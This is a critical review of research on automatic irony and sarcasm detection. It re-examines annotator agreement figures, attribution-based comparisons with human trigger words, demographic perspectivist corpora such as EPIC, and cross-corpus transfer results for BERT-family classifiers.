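Three linguistics students and the study's principal investigator rated each tweet on a seven-point scale of how likely it was to be ironic, with 4 for "not sure". When they chose 5 or more, they also marked the words that had convinced them. Their instructions were to mark the two sides of a contrast, but they could also mark an exaggeration, a rhetorical question or expressive punctuation such as "?!". They had to keep phrases whole and leave out unimportant details, such as "I" and "my" in a tweet about loving it when "my paper gets rejected".

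| Annotator | Tweets judged ironic | Of these, no words marked | Share of tokens marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 153 | 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 110 | 24 | 46% |
| 3 | 158 | 14 | 53% |
| 4 | 147 | 22 | 50% |

The published agreement on the ratings depends heavily on the measure. On the full scale, Fleiss's kappa is 0.89, but Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs of annotators, is 0.42. When the ratings are reduced to ironic (5 to 7) or not (1 to 4), Fleiss's kappa is 0.74 and Cohen's is 0.38. The 0.74 is inconsistent with the counts in the table. Annotators who judged 153, 110, 158 and 147 tweets ironic must have disagreed on at least 25 tweets per pair on average, which limits Fleiss's kappa to 0.70. The 0.38 is possible and would mean that two annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer for about three quarters of the tweets.

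The team compared the trigger words that pairs of annotators marked in tweets both considered ironic. In 78% of these tweets, the two had marked at least one word in common. On average, one annotator marked 59% of the other's trigger words. The Jaccard similarity, the number of words both marked divided by the number at least one marked, was 46%.

We can learn almost nothing about which words the annotators chose from the 78% of tweets where their marks overlap. A tweet has 18 tokens on average, and an annotator typically marked about nine. Two random sets of nine tokens out of 18 have only a 1 in 48,620 chance of not overlapping, so the tweets without overlap must mostly be those in which one annotator marked nothing. The table supports this. If annotators left tweets unmarked independently of each other, at least one of a pair would have marked nothing in about 22% of cases, which matches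 the share without overlap.

The unmarked tweets may also have lowered the 59% figure, so the annotators may agree on trigger words better than the published averages suggest. If those tweets count as zero, the shared portion in the remaining tweets is 0.59/0.78, or about 76%. Two people who each mark about half the tokens at random would share about half of them, which is close to 59% but well below 76%.

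### Turning attributions into shares of importance

The team fine-tuned BERTweet and Twitter-RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained further on tweets, on Annotator 1's labels, holding out the 200 tweets. They then scored each token with Layer Integrated Gradients, one of the methods from the Dutch study. They added up the scores for the pieces of each word, set negative scores to zero and divided by the total, so that each tweet's scores summed to 1. The paper illustrates this with "love getting my papers rejected", followed by a smiling, crying emoticon.

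| | love | getting | my | papers | rejected | :') |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.66 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Share of importance | 0.33 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Trigger word | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The positive scores add up to 1.98, so "love" gets a share of 0.66/1.98 = 0.33. The final step adds the shares of the trigger words, here 0.33 + 0.18 + 0.19 + 0.25 = 0.95. The team calls this sum Accumulated Precise Importance.

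Maladry and colleagues discard negative scores because they believe a single word can't make a tweet non-ironic. But a classifier may still treat a single word as evidence of sincerity, as RobBERT did with ":D". Without the negative scores, the sum also no longer reflects the whole prediction, so two tweets could have identical shares even if one contained strong evidence against irony and the other none.

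Averaged over the four annotators, 53% of the importance fell on the trigger words they marked, for both models. The averages were highest for Annotator 1, who had supplied the training labels, at 65% for BERTweet and 67% for Twitter-RoBERTa. The team takes this as a sign that a model reasons like the person whose labels it learned from.

### The missing baseline

If importance were spread evenly over a tweet, the share on trigger words would equal the share of tokens that the annotator marked. In the example, the annotator marked four of the six tokens, or 67%, so the 95% share on trigger words is 28 points above this baseline. Uneven scores assigned to words at random have the same baseline, because on average the marked words receive importance in proportion to their number.

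| | Even spread | Twitter-RoBERTa | BERTweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four annotators | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Annotator 1 | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Annotator with the lowest score | at least 46% | 36% | 41% |

The models' average is the same as the baseline. For at least one annotator, they did worse than an even spread.

The comparison is approximate because the paper does not specify how the averages treat ironic tweets without trigger words. These tweets score zero whatever the model does. If they count towards one average but not the other, the comparison could shift by about seven points in either direction. They could also explain the lowest scores.

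Annotator 1 provides the cleanest comparison because they left only one ironic tweet unmarked. The models are three to five points above the baseline for this annotator, but that advantage may not involve irony. Annotators were told to leave out unimportant words, and words like "love" and "rejected" are more useful than "my" to almost any text classifier. Testing a sentiment classifier on the same tweets would show how much of the advantage comes from favoring such generally useful words.

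The baseline also weakens the idea that the models reason like the person who labelled their training data. Annotator 1 marked the largest share of tokens, so any set of scores would tend to match this annotator best. The models scored 17 to 19 points higher for Annotator 1 than for the other three on average. Spreading the scores evenly across tokens would give a 12-point gap, and the unmarked tweets could account for the remaining 5 to 7 points.

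The team also converted the attributions into yes-or-no marks so that it could apply the agreement measures it had used for the human annotators. One version counted a token as a trigger word if its share of the importance exceeded a threshold. A threshold of 10% selected about three tokens per tweet, and 2% selected about as many as the annotators had marked. Another version selected the highest-scoring tokens, as many as the human had marked. By these measures the models came fairly close to human agreement, and they nearly always found at least one trigger word. But three random tokens from an 18-token tweet with nine trigger words would include at least one 90% of the time. The measures are not informative without results for random selections of the same size, which the team did not report.

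None of this proves that the models ignore trigger words. Layer Integrated Gradients may fail to show a preference for them, since in the Dutch study it gave weight to irrelevant function words in a third of the tweets. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which the same method typically attributed the predictions of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned to detect sarcasm, to uninformative tokens such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker. The model slightly outperformed humans on its test set, so it must have used something in the words. Maladry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the method's accuracy from the model's behaviour.

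### What marked words reveal about reasons

Even a perfect match between attributions and trigger words wouldn't show why the words matter to the model. A reader marks "love" and "rejected" because the praise doesn't fit the event. As explained earlier, a classifier can give both words high scores without relating one to the other, and the comparison would still count this as complete agreement.

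Sincere tweets could help to separate these possibilities. Readers would find no irony in "love getting my papers accepted" and mark nothing. If the classifier still labeled it ironic because of "love", its match with the human marks in the original tweet would have been a coincidence. The study couldn't detect this because annotators marked words only in tweets they considered ironic.

Trigger words also leave out reasons that aren't in the text. For the earlier Dutch tweet about organic food in plastic packaging, a reader could mark "organic" and "plastic", but not the knowledge that makes the praise ironic. Annotator 2 marked nothing in 22% of the tweets they found ironic, perhaps because the irony in many of them did not come from particular words.

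People also disagree about how a text is ironic, even when they know that it is. Balestrucci, Oliverio and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Understanding of Irony through Rhetorical Figures*, asked six people with linguistic training to identify the rhetorical figures in 200 ironic Italian replies. Their average agreement was only 0.20 by Fleiss's kappa. It was highest for rhetorical questions (0.43), which usually have a question mark, and below 0.10 for euphemism and for oxymoron or paradox. Annotators could choose several of eight categories and had guidelines based on earlier irony research, so a lack of instructions probably doesn't explain the low agreement. If trained readers differ this much, there may be no single human explanation for a model to match.

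Written explanations can include the missing knowledge. In *Understanding Irony through Explanations and Background Knowledge*, Maladry, Lefever and colleagues found that GPT-4 and fine-tuned Llama 3 models could write explanations of ironic English tweets that human judges rated highly. But a good explanation may not describe how the model that wrote it, or any other model, classified the tweet.

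The trigger words would be more useful for an ablation. If readers no longer find a tweet ironic after its trigger words are deleted, a classifier that still labels it ironic must be relying on something else. Annotators often marked half the tweet, so the test would work best with the few words that all four marked.

### Accuracy on uncertain and disputed tweets

Maladry and colleagues found BERTweet less accurate on tweets that Annotator 1 had rated with low confidence. This comparison is unreliable for non-ironic tweets. Of the 2,804 tweets at the two lowest points of the scale, 2,396 are original non-ironic tweets that nobody rated again, and most of these came from outside the hashtag search. The 179 tweets at the next point all came from the hashtag search, so a classifier that had learned to recognise a tweet's source would do worse on them however confident the annotator was.

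The comparison is fairer for the ironic tweets, because they all came from the same search. Of these, 271 were rated 5 and 1,461 were rated 6 or 7, and BERTweet was again more accurate on the tweets with confident ratings.

The team then grouped the 200 shared tweets by how much the four annotators disagreed. It compared the model's answers with each annotator's labels and averaged the four accuracies. The average was lower where the annotators disagreed, partly because disagreement limits how high it can be. When two annotators answer "ironic" and two answer "not ironic", either answer matches exactly two of them, so the average accuracy is always 50%. In a three-to-one split it can't be higher than 75%.

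Suppose a model matches the majority label 80% of the time, whether the four annotators are unanimous or split three to one. Its accuracy, averaged over the annotators' labels, would be 80% on unanimous tweets, 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% on tweets with one dissenter, and 50% on even splits. The downward trend would appear even though disputed tweets were no harder for the model. A better test would compare only how often the model matches the majority label in unanimous and three-to-one cases.

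In the even splits, the model agreed with some annotators much more than with others. Maladry and colleagues suggest that it models irony more like the annotators it agreed with most. But a model that often answers "ironic" will agree more with Annotator 3, who found 158 ironic tweets, than with Annotator 2, who found 110. Researchers have to train several models on labels from different people to find out whether a model learns its annotators' cues.

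### The EPIC corpus

*EPIC* (Frenda, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a corpus built for this purpose. It has 3,000 short exchanges, each with a post and a reply, half from Twitter and half from Reddit. Equal numbers come from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers selected the exchanges by location or forum rather than by searching for irony hashtags, so the labels don't depend on a hashtag that was later deleted.

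Crowdworkers from the same five countries decided whether each reply was ironic, given the post. After two were excluded for failing the attention checks, 74 remained, each of whom labelled about 200 exchanges. Each exchange received 4.7 labels on average. At least one person disagreed with the others in two thirds of the exchanges. A majority judged 649 replies ironic and 2,118 not ironic, and the other 233 were ties.

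The researchers grouped the annotators by gender, age and country and fine-tuned a BERT model on each group's labels. *Does Anyone See the Irony Here?*, also from 2023, recreated these eleven models to study which patterns each one associates with irony. The table shows the data used for each model and its F1 on held-out labels from the same group.

| Group | Annotators | Labelled exchanges | Ironic | F1 |
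|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 35 | 1,965 | 26% | 0.538 |
| Men | 39 | 2,015 | 27% | 0.613 |
| Boomers (58 and over) | 3 | 439 | 36% | 0.484 |
| Generation X (42–57) | 22 | 1,766 | 23% | 0.483 |
| Generation Y (26–41) | 38 | 1,974 | 29% | 0.574 |
| Generation Z (25 and under) | 10 | 1,140 | 28% | 0.601 |
| United Kingdom | 15 | 1,373 | 30% | 0.533 |
| India | 15 | 1,164 | 29% | 0.432 |
| Ireland | 15 | 1,300 | 26% | 0.521 |
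| United States | 14 | 1,359 | 26% | 0.461 |
| Australia | 15 | 1,368 | 33% | 0.435 |

Some of these models barely learned the task. The Indian model's F1 is 0.432, but the paper doesn't say whether this is for the ironic class or an average over both classes. On the Indian labels, always answering "ironic" would score about 0.45 on the ironic class, and always answering "not ironic" would have a macro F1 of about 0.42. The model's score is hardly different from either. The Australian model isn't much better. Patterns in these models' answers are therefore poor evidence of what Indian or Australian readers find ironic.

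### Shared and differing patterns

*Does Anyone See the Irony Here?* applied all eleven models to the same 553 exchanges. It used the chi-squared statistic to measure how strongly each model's answers were associated with emotion words, offensive words and grammatical features.

For most models, the strongest associations were with negative emotions such as disgust, contempt and remorse, and with a mixture of negative and positive emotions. Certain kinds of offensive language also stood out, including words for male genitalia, moral failings and physical disabilities. Adverbial phrases were the only grammatical feature that mattered for most models. Of all these features, the mixture of emotions is the closest to an ironic clash, but it measures only how much the emotion words in a text vary, not what the emotions are directed at.

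Other associations differed between groups. Like the American and Australian models, those trained on labels from women and Generation Y had stronger associations with negative sentiment. Emotional contrast stood out for the Irish model. Words about crime, professions and animals had stronger associations in the men's model than in the women's. Intensifiers and phrases without a verb mattered mainly for the boomer model, and connecting words mainly for the Indian one.

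The size of these differences is hard to judge because the paper rescales the chi-squared values and shows them only as colours in heatmaps. A high value shows that a feature is associated with the model's answers, but not whether it makes "ironic" more or less likely. With dozens of features and eleven models, some differences will also arise by chance.

The models' predictions allow a rough comparison of the groups. In the original EPIC experiments, the men's and women's models made the same prediction for 85% of test exchanges. Agreement between the country models ranged from 88% (Ireland and the United Kingdom) to 97% (Australia and India), and between the age-group models from 71% (boomers and Generation Y) to 87% (Generations X and Z). Frenda and colleagues take these figures as evidence that the groups perceive irony differently, particularly by age and gender.

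The high agreement isn't evidence of shared cues either, because the models rarely answered "ironic". In the recreated experiment, each model labelled an average of about 56 of the 553 exchanges (10%) ironic. Two models that each labelled a random 10% of the exchanges ironic would agree on 82% of them, almost all non-ironic. Only 26 exchanges were labelled ironic by at least five models, and none by more than eight.

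The differences between groups in the humans' own labels are smaller and less certain. Frenda and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each annotator agreed with the overall majority. The averages were 0.466 for men and 0.478 for women, and 0.413 for Indian annotators and 0.500 for Irish ones (p = 0.062). The clearest difference was between Asian annotators (0.414) and White annotators (0.493), with p = 0.026. This is weak evidence because the team looked at six characteristics.

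The source of an exchange may be another cue that annotators and models share. Annotators found irony in 27% of the Reddit exchanges in the test set but in only 14% of the Twitter ones. The models followed the same pattern, with 63% of the exchanges they labelled ironic coming from Reddit. Reddit replies are longer and contain fewer usernames, links and emoji, so a model could learn part of this difference without understanding the replies.

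### The effect of sparse labels

Each exchange has about five labels spread across five countries, so each country averages slightly less than one label per exchange. The "majority vote" of American annotators on an exchange is therefore often one American's opinion. The boomer model depends on only three people. Its preference for short phrases without verbs could easily come from one of them, or from a handful of replies such as "Yo crazy dude", which it labelled ironic.

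The groups also labelled different exchanges, so the models differ in their training texts as well as their annotators. To isolate the effect of the annotators, researchers could train models on labels from randomly chosen groups of 15 people. If those models differed as much as the Irish and British ones, nationality would not be needed to explain the difference.

Balestrucci and colleagues used this kind of control in their study of rhetorical figures. They measured how far their six annotators split along group lines and compared this with random groupings. The split by gender was 6% smaller than in the random groupings, but the split by generation was 31% larger, so they concluded that generation polarises annotators. However, each generation had only two members, and six people can be divided into three pairs in only 15 ways. Even if the real generations had produced the largest split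 of all, there would be a one in 15 chance of that happening at random.

Having models predict a reader's labels on new texts is a direct way to test whether they can learn that reader's cues. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) set this task in a contest using MultiPICo, a larger corpus of 18,778 exchanges in nine languages with labels from 506 people. The baseline, which always predicted the most frequent label, had an error rate of 0.316. The winning system reduced this to 0.289, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

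The winner fine-tuned a large language model and gave it examples of how each annotator had labelled other texts. These examples improved its predictions on all the contest's datasets, while demographic information had a negligible effect. Another team, which used RoBERTa, found that nationality and ethnicity helped, but its error rate of 0.311 was not significantly better than the baseline. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that several studies reporting gains from demographics never tested whether simply identifying the annotator would work as well. A model may use age and nationality mainly to work out which individual gave the label, and studies without that comparison can't rule this out.

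A model may learn how a person tends to label texts without learning which cues they respond to. On the contest's English sarcasm dataset, where people rated replies from 1 to 6, the winner's average error was about a third lower than the baseline's. Part of that improvement could come from predicting 1 for an annotator who usually chooses 1 and 3 for one who usually chooses 3, regardless of the text. A fair baseline would predict each annotator's most frequent rating. The contest also tested models only on annotators in the training data, so its results don't show how well a model would predict a new reader's judgements.

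## Testing a classifier on a different corpus

A classifier that relies on patterns specific to one corpus should do badly on a corpus collected and labelled by other people. Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a later encoder, DeBERTa, on each of four sarcasm corpora and tested every model on the others. RoBERTa trained on debate posts scored 0.80 on held-out debate posts but only 0.39 to 0.54 on the other corpora, which suggests that it relied on such patterns. However, the corpora also differ in the kinds of sarcasm they contain and in who labelled them, which may account for some of the drop. Several other low scores in the study come from models that had learned very little even about their own corpus.

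### The four corpora

- Debate posts: UCSC's *Sarcasm Corpus V2* has 9,386 posts from online debate sites, on topics such as abortion and gun control. Nine annotators judged each post, and much of the sarcasm is aggressive. The corpus has separate parts for general sarcasm, rhetorical questions and hyperbole, and every hyperbole post contains a cue word for exaggeration.
- Television dialogue: MUStARD has 690 lines from shows such as *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. Annotators labelled the videos, but the classifiers received only the words.
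- Author-labelled tweets: iSarcasmEval has 3,801 English tweets, 1,067 of them sarcastic according to the people who wrote them. Many of these writers make fun of themselves.
- Simulated conversations: for their own corpus, Jang and Frassinelli asked 188 people to type replies to a friend or colleague called Steve in 72 imagined situations. When Steve gave a watering can to someone without plants, one reply was "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." The writers then rated the sarcasm of their own replies, and other people rated it too.

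Jang and Frassinelli balanced the classes in every corpus and averaged each score over 20 training runs. The table gives the results for BERT and RoBERTa without preceding context, using readers' labels for the conversations. Scores on a model's own corpus are in bold.

| Trained on | Model | Conversations | Television | Debates | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | BERT | **0.70** | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
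| Conversations | RoBERTa | **0.70** | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Television | BERT | 0.52 | **0.63** | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Television | RoBERTa | 0.40 | **0.44** | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Debates | BERT | 0.44 | 0.46 | **0.77** | 0.45 |
| Debates | RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.49 | **0.80** | 0.54 |
| Tweets | BERT | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | **0.59** |
| Tweets | RoBERTa | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.44 | **0.42** |

### What guessing would score

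Jang and Frassinelli call these numbers F-scores but don't say which kind. On balanced data, a program that always predicts the same class has an F1 of 0.67 on that class and 0 on the other, so its macro F1 is 0.33. In the full results, fourteen scores lie between 0.34 and 0.36 and none is lower, so the measure is almost certainly macro F1. Tossing a coin would score about 0.50.

By that standard, most of the transfer scores are no better than guessing. But a model that scores below 0.50 may still have learned something useful. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of the sarcastic posts sarcastic and only 2% of the others. It is five times as likely to apply that label to a sarcastic post as to any other post, yet its macro F1 is 0.43, because it labels nearly every post "not sarcastic". This can happen when a new kind of text shifts all of a model's probabilities in the same direction. A different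 threshold would then recover some of the lost performance.

The F1 of the sarcastic class can also understate what a classifier has learned. *Effectiveness of Data-Driven Induction of Semantic Spaces and Traditional Classifiers* (2019) tested transfer with older methods. One classifier trained on another corpus scored 0.665 on debate posts, slightly less than the 0.667 it would have scored by always answering "sarcastic". But its precision of 0.58 and recall of 0.78 imply an accuracy of about 61%, so it had learned a little.

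A measure without a threshold would avoid both problems. One such measure is how often a model gives a sarcastic text a higher probability of being sarcastic than a non-sarcastic one. Jang and Frassinelli report only F-scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop a new threshold would eliminate.

### Models that had barely trained

Every model went through its training data twice in batches of 64, whatever the size of the corpus. Training used 64% of each corpus. For the television models, that was about 440 examples, or seven batches per pass, so they had only about 14 weight updates. The tweet models had about 44, the conversation models about 96 and the debate models about 188.

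RoBERTa's scores on the corpus it was trained on rise with the number of training updates, except that the two lowest are nearly tied: 0.44 for television, 0.42 for tweets, 0.70 for conversations and 0.80 for debates. DeBERTa has almost the same pattern. RoBERTa would average 0.44 if 13 of its 20 runs always gave the same answer and the other seven scored 0.63. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa models that scored this low on their own corpus had learned little that could transfer, so their low scores on other corpora are weak evidence about generalisation.

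BERT learned more from the same few updates, and its results are more informative. When trained on tweets, it scored 0.59 both on other tweets and on debate posts, the best debate score of any model trained on a different corpus. That score is weak, but it did not drop even though the tweets are by people making fun of themselves and the debate posts are by people insulting each other about gun control.

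The debate models are the clearest case of failed transfer. All three scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on their own corpus, so they had learned to separate the two classes there, but none scored above 0.54 on any other corpus.

Jang and Frassinelli conclude that models trained on their own conversation corpus generalise best, and they credit the way they collected it. The best of these models, RoBERTa trained with readers' labels and context, scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on the other corpora. This is a real advantage over the debate models, but it is only four to seven points above chance. The advantage over the models trained on television and tweets mostly reflects how little training those models had.

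### Adding context and pooling the corpora

Irony often depends on what came before, so Jang and Frassinelli also trained models on the conversations and television lines with the preceding context attached. Adding the context raised scores on the same corpus by at most 0.03.

Even that small gain may not come from relating a reply to its context. The conversation corpus has only 72 situations, each with 60 or 128 replies, so unless the researchers kept whole situations out of training, nearly every test situation would also appear in the training data. They had written half of the first 32 situations to provoke sarcasm by making Steve silly or annoying. A model could therefore improve by learning which situations attract sarcastic replies.

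Jang and Frassinelli found no effect of context on transfer, but the results in their table vary somewhat by model. For BERT and RoBERTa, adding context to the conversations raised the scores on debates and tweets by three to eight points in all eight comparisons. For DeBERTa, the changes ranged from a gain of four points to a loss of twelve. Context also lengthens the average conversation text from 11 words to about 50, close to the length of a debate post, so BERT and RoBERTa may have benefited from the length alone. Many of the higher scores are still close to 0.50, so the gains could simply mean that the models' answers became less one-sided.

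Training BERT on all four corpora together gave an average score of 0.71. Jang and Frassinelli compare this with the two best scores on single corpora, 0.77 for debates and 0.73 for conversations with context, and conclude that pooling did not help. It is fairer to compare 0.71 with the average score of the four separate models, each tested on its own corpus. That average is 0.67, or 0.72 if larger corpora count for more, so one model did about as well as four specialised ones. The pooled model may have learned something common to all four corpora, or it may have learned to recognise each corpus and apply its cues. Training on three corpora and testing on the fourth would show which.

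Simple pooling may also be a poor way to combine corpora. Parde and Nielsen (2018), in *#SarcasmDetection is soooo general!*, compared it with domain adaptation, which adjusts the training for differences between the sources. Adaptation outperformed both pooling and training on the target corpus alone. It helped even when a model trained only on the outside corpus scored far below the baseline, so two corpora can share useful patterns although direct transfer between them fails.

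### Anger in debates, agreement in conversations

To find out what BERT had learned from each corpus, Jang and Frassinelli compared the sarcastic texts recognised only by the model trained on the same corpus with those recognised only by models trained on other corpora. They used LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. A category that is much more common in the first group may be a cue specific to that corpus.

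In the debates, these categories included anger and other negative emotions, swearing, online abbreviations and hesitations such as "hmm". In the television lines they were family and "drives", a category for words about success and reward, perhaps because the characters in *The Big Bang Theory* often talk about achievement. The conversations had many words of agreement, such as "ok" and "yes", and many religious words, mostly from exclamations like "oh my god". The analysis gave no categories for the tweets, because the tweet model never recognised a sarcastic tweet that all the other models missed.

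None of these categories describes a clash between an evaluation and its subject, and a classifier relying on surface cues would use words like "damn" and "yes". But the analysis covers only sarcastic texts. If sincere posts are angry just as often, anger alone can't help a model tell the two apart. The debate model may also have recognised these posts by other features that happen to occur in angry writing. A more direct test would be to delete the swear words and check whether the predictions change, as in the Dutch experiment with intensifiers.

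### Labels from authors and labels from readers

The tweets were labelled for sarcasm by the people who wrote them, and the debates by third parties. Third-party labels record what a reader perceived, which may not be what the writer intended. Oprea and Magdy (2019) argue in *iSarcasm* that datasets had neglected intention, so they asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets the users had already posted. Each user also explained the sarcasm in the sarcastic tweet and rephrased the tweet without it.

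After a linguist removed unclear cases, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained. None of them contained #sarcasm or a similar hashtag, so a hashtag search like the one that produced the SemEval corpus would have missed them all. The later iSarcasmEval corpus uses the same method.

Three readers then judged each test tweet, and Oprea and Magdy took the majority answer. The readers recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, but also found sarcasm in 50 of the 372 tweets whose authors had intended none. Their F1 for the sarcastic class was 0.616. Oprea and Magdy conclude that researchers should not trust third-party labels. That is right if the goal is to recover what the author meant, but readers' labels are the relevant ones for studying how a text affects its audience.

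The conversation corpus has both author and third-party labels for the same replies, so it is the best place to compare them. All three encoders scored three to five points higher with third-party labels. Jang and Frassinelli suggest that language models resemble observers, who have only external cues to a speaker's motives. A simpler explanation may be that combining ratings from four or six readers per reply removes some of the noise in a single author's rating.

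### The fall from 0.75 to 0.33

Jang and Frassinelli cite earlier research in which models trained on third-party labels fell from an F-score of 0.75 to 0.33 when tested on author labels. These figures match the averages of two tables by Oprea and Magdy, who tested seven older neural networks without pretrained encoders on iSarcasm. The networks' published scores on earlier corpora average 0.75. On iSarcasm they averaged 0.33, and the best reached 0.364.

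The two averages aren't comparable, because only 19% of the iSarcasm test tweets are sarcastic. A classifier that finds 75% of the sarcastic tweets and mislabels 25% of the others would have an F1 of 0.75 on balanced data but 0.53 on iSarcasm. The rest of the fall reflects worse performance, as the networks scored hardly better than the 0.32 that always answering "sarcastic" would get on iSarcasm. The best one, MIARN, compares every pair of words to look for incongruity. It found 79% of the sarcastic tweets but also labelled about 60% of the others sarcastic.

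It is less certain that the fall is related to transfer from third-party to author labels. Two of the four earlier corpora took their labels from hashtags or from the "/s" that Reddit users add to sarcastic comments, not from third parties. Oprea and Magdy also don't make clear whether they retrained the networks on iSarcasm. If they did, the low scores would show that these networks couldn't learn author labels from a few thousand tweets, and wouldn't be evidence about transfer.

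### How well people recover the author's intention

In *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!*, Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues (2022) had five native speakers judge each of the 1,400 English test tweets in iSarcasmEval. They compared the speakers' answers with those of a system combining RoBERTa, DeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which had performed best in a contest on the same tweets.

| | Sarcastic tweets recognised | Other tweets labelled sarcastic | F1, sarcastic class |
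|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five readers | 161 of 200 | 164 of 1,200 | 0.613 |
| Best system | 128 of 200 | 95 of 1,200 | 0.605 |
| Always "sarcastic" | 200 of 200 | 1,200 of 1,200 | 0.25 |

Individual readers averaged 0.523. These scores are low mainly because sarcasm is rare in the test set. With the same error rates on balanced data, the readers' majority vote would have a macro F1 of about 0.83 and the best system about 0.78.

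This changes how to interpret Jang and Frassinelli's tweet results. On balanced tweets from the same corpus, their BERT scored 0.59 and their RoBERTa 0.42. The contest system was an ensemble tuned for this task, so we would expect it to score somewhat higher. But the size of the gap suggests that training for 44 updates limited their models' scores more than the author labels did.

The readers and the system had similar F1 scores but often disagreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.52). The readers recognised 42 sarcastic tweets that the system missed, including "Politicians are so honest it melts my heart", where the irony depends on politicians' reputation. The system recognised only nine that the readers missed. One was "Wow, work is just so rewarding and fulfilling right now", which contains strong praise and nothing that conflicts with it. A classifier that associates emphatic praise with sarcasm,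 as RobBERT seemed to do in Dutch, would label this tweet correctly without any information about the writer's job. But it should also have caught the tweet about politicians, so this association can't be the system's only rule.

### Topic bias in English, Spanish and Italian

A classifier can fail on a new corpus because the topics differ, even when both corpora use the same kind of label. If most training posts about journals are ironic complaints, "paper" becomes a bias word that the model associates with irony. The model will then mislabel some sincere posts in a corpus where researchers mostly announce their publications.

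In *Cross-Domain and Cross-Language Irony Detection*, Ortega-Bueno, Rosso and Fersini examined how much topic bias there is in English, Spanish and Italian benchmark corpora. They used BERTweet for English, BERT models for Spanish and Italian, and multilingual BERT. Reducing the topic bias helped the models generalise beyond their training data.

Masking topic words is one way to reduce this bias. The running example would become "I love it when my ___ gets ___". The mask hides the shortcut, but it also hides one side of the clash, since "rejected" makes "love" ironic. A classifier that compared the two sides should therefore do worse after masking. If masking instead improves a classifier's score on a new corpus, the classifier was probably using the topic words as shortcuts more often than as the subject of an evaluation.

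An improvement from hiding topics supports the explanation that models transfer poorly because they rely on shallow cues. If they failed only because each corpus contained its own kind of irony, hiding the topics would not help. The improvement doesn't show whether the models then rely on the clash that makes a text ironic or on intensifiers and interjections that work in several corpora.

### Shallow cues or different kinds of sarcasm

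Jang and Frassinelli attribute the poor transfer mainly to the variety of sarcasm. Mocking an opponent in a debate is different from teasing a friend about his procrastination, and a model trained only on the first kind may not recognise the second.

Still, the corpora have much in common. The linguist who checked iSarcasm sorted the sarcastic tweets into six categories, and 73% fell into two that differ only in whether the writer obviously criticises someone. In both, the tweet contradicts the actual situation. A classifier that had learned to notice such contradictions in debates should recognise many of them in tweets, even when the tone is milder. It could still fail if it doesn't know enough about the situation.

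*Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (2025) separates the form of the sarcasm from its source by treating the general sarcasm, rhetorical questions and hyperbole in the debate corpus as three datasets and comparing them with other datasets, including the SemEval tweets. BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet averaged 0.76 when trained and tested on the same debate dataset, and about 0.75 when trained on one debate dataset and tested on another. When they were trained on a debate dataset and tested on the SemEval tweets, or the reverse, the average was only 0.51.

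The models' scores thus barely fell when the data changed from hyperbole to rhetorical questions, but they lost nearly all their performance when the website changed. The paper suggests that the debate datasets transfer well because they share a platform and a group of annotators. Shallow cues explain these results better than differences in rhetorical form do. Differences in purpose could still play a part, because the sarcasm on a debate site may be hostile whatever form it takes.

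Classifiers transferred poorly between SemEval and the author-labelled tweets, with an average score of 0.49, even though both sets came from the same platform. The sets differ in how researchers found the tweets, who labelled them, and how many are sarcastic (half of the SemEval tweets but only 14% of the author-labelled ones). Any of these differences could have lowered the scores.

Transfer from debates to tweets worked much better in an experiment from July 2026. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained the base version of XLM-RoBERTa on the whole debate corpus and tested it on the SemEval tweets, where it reached a macro F1 of 0.642. He describes this as a drop of 14.6 points from the model's 0.788 on debates. But the tweets are harder for any model, and XLM-RoBERTa trained on the tweets themselves scored only 0.688. Measured against that, training on the wrong corpus cost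 less than five points. (Haroon's near-zero score for the opposite direction comes from a run with a technical error.)

Text length can't explain the score of 0.642. Sarcastic debate posts average 42 words and the others 56, so a model could learn that short posts tend to be sarcastic. But the tweets average 14 words in both classes, so a model that relied on length would have labelled almost all of them ironic and scored about 0.33. The model must therefore have learned something else from the debates that also works on tweets. It need not have been the clash, since a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.66 when trained on the tweets.

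The amount of training data may explain part of the difference between Haroon's result and the average of 0.51. He trained on all 9,386 debate posts, while the 2025 experiment used one debate dataset at a time, the smallest of which had fewer than 1,000 training posts. Haroon also reports only one training run, and irony scores can vary by several points between runs.

*SEVADE* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.67 on the SemEval tweets after training on an earlier version of the debate corpus, "over 27%" better than RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score would be about 0.40 if this means percentage points and about 0.53 if it means a relative gain. In SEVADE, several agents based on language models analyse different aspects of a text before the system classifies it. According to the paper, the agents find general signals of sarcasm, whereas ordinary classifiers learn the peculiarities of a dataset. But the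 agents may have had this ability before any training on the debates. Testing a version without that training would show how much the system learned from it.

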